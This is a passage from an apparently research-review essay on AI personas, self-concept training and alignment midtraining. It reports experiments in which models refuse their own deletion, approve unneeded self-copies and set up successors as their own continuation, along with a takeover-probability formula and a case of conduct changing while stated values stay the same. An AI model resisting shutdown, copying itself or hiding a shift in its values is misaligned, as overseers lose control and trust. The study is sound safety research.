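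On the instance-persona view, a new subject appears when the character changes from the bookkeeper to the ruler. The score would then correctly describe the ruler but would not apply to the bookkeeper. One difficulty is that the ruler begins with full access to the bookkeeper's memories.

The model-persona view identifies the subject with the mechanisms that produce a particular character in every conversation where it appears. The grandiose ruler would be the same subject each time a user elicited it, so one high score would be evidence about many conversations. But the view requires characters to fall into distinct, recurring types. Beckmann and Butlin find partial evidence of this for the Assistant, an "evil" persona and perhaps Aura, the AI persona that believes it has experiences.

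They also ran two small experiments on Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation that gradually turned the model into Aura. In one, they kept the activations near the Assistant's end of the Assistant Axis, but only while the model was writing. The scores on the user's messages hardly changed, so the axis may describe the user during those messages. A monitor that averaged a trait score over a whole transcript could therefore mix the user's character with the model's.

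In the other experiment, they shifted some of the model's stored vectors by about 15% toward the Assistant and left the text unchanged. The model had stored these vectors while processing its own earlier replies, and it uses them when writing new ones. When asked who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials, and the edited model called itself a language model in all ten. The model's current character evidently comes partly from the activations stored for its earlier replies.

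Research on self-recognition gives some reason to single out the Assistant. Asvin G. and Lindsey had Llama 3.1 70B Instruct write text as one persona and process it as another. Its next-token predictions were most confident when the default Assistant was both the writer and the reader. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) concludes that, to the extent that a model has a self, it is the Assistant. Recognizing text is not the same as having a tendency to act, however, and a developer remains responsible for the other characters. If $x$ is the situation, the chance that the deployed system takes control is

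$$P(\text{takes control} \mid x) = \sum_k P(k \mid x)\,P(\text{takes control} \mid k, x)$$

Suppose the model stays in its default character, the Assistant, in 999,000 of a million conversations and never takes control in them. In the other 1,000, it plays characters who take control half the time. That gives 500 incidents, but a researcher who studied only the Assistant would predict none. A direction that tracks the character being played can help estimate the formula's second factor, how often a character takes control. The Assistant Axis can help estimate the first, how often the model plays each character. A router's goals would also affect the first factor.

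### Training a model on what it is

If a model acts on its picture of itself, changing that picture should change its choices. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested this by teaching five open-weight models what the word "I" refers to. For each model, they trained one version to identify with its weights, one with the process currently running (the instance variant), one with its model family, one with its goal and one with its stable preferences.

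The researchers trained each version on 1,200 questions and answers about what it is and when it would cease to exist. The weights variant, for example, learned that it ends when its exact parameters no longer exist anywhere. The researchers excluded any statement or hint of a preference, desire, intention or action, and had another language model check every pair, so the training data contained no instruction to protect anything.

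They then asked the models to approve or decline proposals to permanently end one of these five things. The proposals stated that both options met the team's requirements, so the models had no practical reason to object. The table shows how often the models declined to end the thing in the left column. The three rates are averages over the five models, calculated from the paper's appendix.

| What the variant identifies with | Original models | This variant | Average of the other four variants | Change reported in the paper |
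|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 53% | 71% | 24% | +45 points |
| Running process | 29% | 62% | 7% | +52 points |
| Model family | 39% | 82% | 58% | +27 points |
| Goal | 69% | 69% | 62% | +8 points |
| Preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% | +24 points |

Judging by the appendix, the changes in the last column are much closer to the differences between each variant and the other four than to the increases over the original models that Hao and Ho describe. Training made the variants more protective than the original models of their weights, running process and family, but not of their goals or preferences, which the original models already defended most of the time. The original models' averages are uncertain because gpt-oss-120b often refused to answer. It reached a decision on deleting its weights in only 9 of 64 attempts.

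Hao and Ho conclude that a self-concept redirects resistance instead of raising it overall, and the appendix mostly supports this. Across all five proposals, the original models declined 57% of the time, compared with 54% for the preference variant, 52% for the weights variant, 37% for the goal variant and 33% for the family variant. Only the instance variant declined more often than the original models, at 73%. The family variant declined the deletion of its own parameters 5% of the time, far less often than the original models, but defended its family in 82% of cases.

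This would complicate any test of a self-preservation direction. A researcher who tested only with threats to delete a model's weights would find the family variant willing to cooperate. Both variants might represent self-preservation in the same way and differ only in which events they treat as their own end. Hao and Ho did not examine activations, so their results can't confirm this.

The models also drew conclusions about copies. The original models almost never identified an identical deployment as themselves, but the weights variant did in 70% of answers and the preference variant in 83%, while the instance variant never did. The weights variant approved its own shutdown 74% of the time when an identical copy would take over, and 18% when the replacement was an unrelated model.

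Some of the changes come closer to power-seeking. When a proposal would create a copy that the task didn't need, the original models approved copying themselves 15% of the time. The four variants whose "I" can exist in several places at once did so 42% to 53% of the time, compared with 24% for the instance variant. They also became more willing to approve copies of an unrelated model, though by less. When choosing how to set up a successor, the original models had it follow the human operator in 96% of answers. The family, goal and preference variants trained it to be their own continuation in 43% to 48% of answers.

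Persona selection offers a simple explanation. Most characters in human writing don't want to stop existing, so a model that learns when its character would end can infer what that character would object to. But the models' choices may reflect a broader view about AI systems rather than concern for themselves. Hao and Ho also had three of the models decide whether an unrelated deployment's successor should keep that deployment's defining feature and learn to identify with it. The trained variants chose almost as they did for their own successors.

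The results also concern only what models choose in short written scenarios, with one training run for each variant. No model could actually copy itself or block a shutdown.

### What remains of the distinction

Experiments that train models on documents about AI show how a model's concept of AI in general, its concept of itself and the way it tends to act can differ, even if the Assistant is a character.

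Earlier work by Tice and colleagues suggests a close connection between what a model reads about AIs and what it does. Their model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs made far fewer misaligned choices. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of the base model's training gave most of this benefit: the finished chat model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present from the start. But their models were small, and in the test they picked between two described actions.

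OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. One version was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the versions differed in the expected order, but by less than in the original study. In chat tests, the two versions trained on documents about AI behaved similarly to each other on most measures, and at least as well as the version that was not. The researchers suggest that training on documents about alignment made the issue more salient, whichever way the AIs in them behaved. On agentic tasks, including tests for secret rule-breaking and coding problems that a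 model could pass only by cheating, the three versions' averages were indistinguishable.

A model can therefore learn a good deal about misbehaving AIs without developing a tendency to act like them. However, OpenAI notes that more documents, or different ones, might have had a larger effect.

Documents can also influence how a model interprets later examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models can adopt different values after identical fine-tuning if they were first trained on different descriptions of how they should behave. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how robust this effect is, using an invented world in which a model decides which ship to send on a trading run, either by following a charter of rules or by choosing the most profitable option.

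In one experiment, GLM-4.5-Air was trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, then fine-tuned on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and profit favored the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning decisions with ones that favored profit over the charter reduced this to 13%.

The two versions remained much alike in conversation, although the conduct of one had changed almost completely. The version that now mostly chose profit could still recall the charter's rules, and it endorsed the charter and claimed to prefer rules to profit about as often as the other version did. An auditor who only asked it about its values would have missed the change, and a direction found from those answers might miss it too.

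The documents did have some effect on whether a model followed rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's rules out of the fine-tuning decisions. A GLM model that had been given documents about these rules followed them 53% of the time, compared with 19% for one that had not. But the documents included examples of the rules in use, and the effect was smaller when the researchers replaced these examples with general descriptions.

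A tendency can also appear without any documents that describe it. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues trained versions of Gemma 4 by trial and error on decisions where the charter and profit agreed. After this training, even the version that had read about neither kind of dispatcher chose profit slightly more than half the time when the two conflicted and it answered without written reasoning. When the charter version could reason in writing, it often discussed the charter, and sometimes quoted it word for word, before choosing the profitable ship. A direction for the charter would presumably score high on that reasoning, and a researcher who used that score to predict the model's choice would predict the wrong ship.
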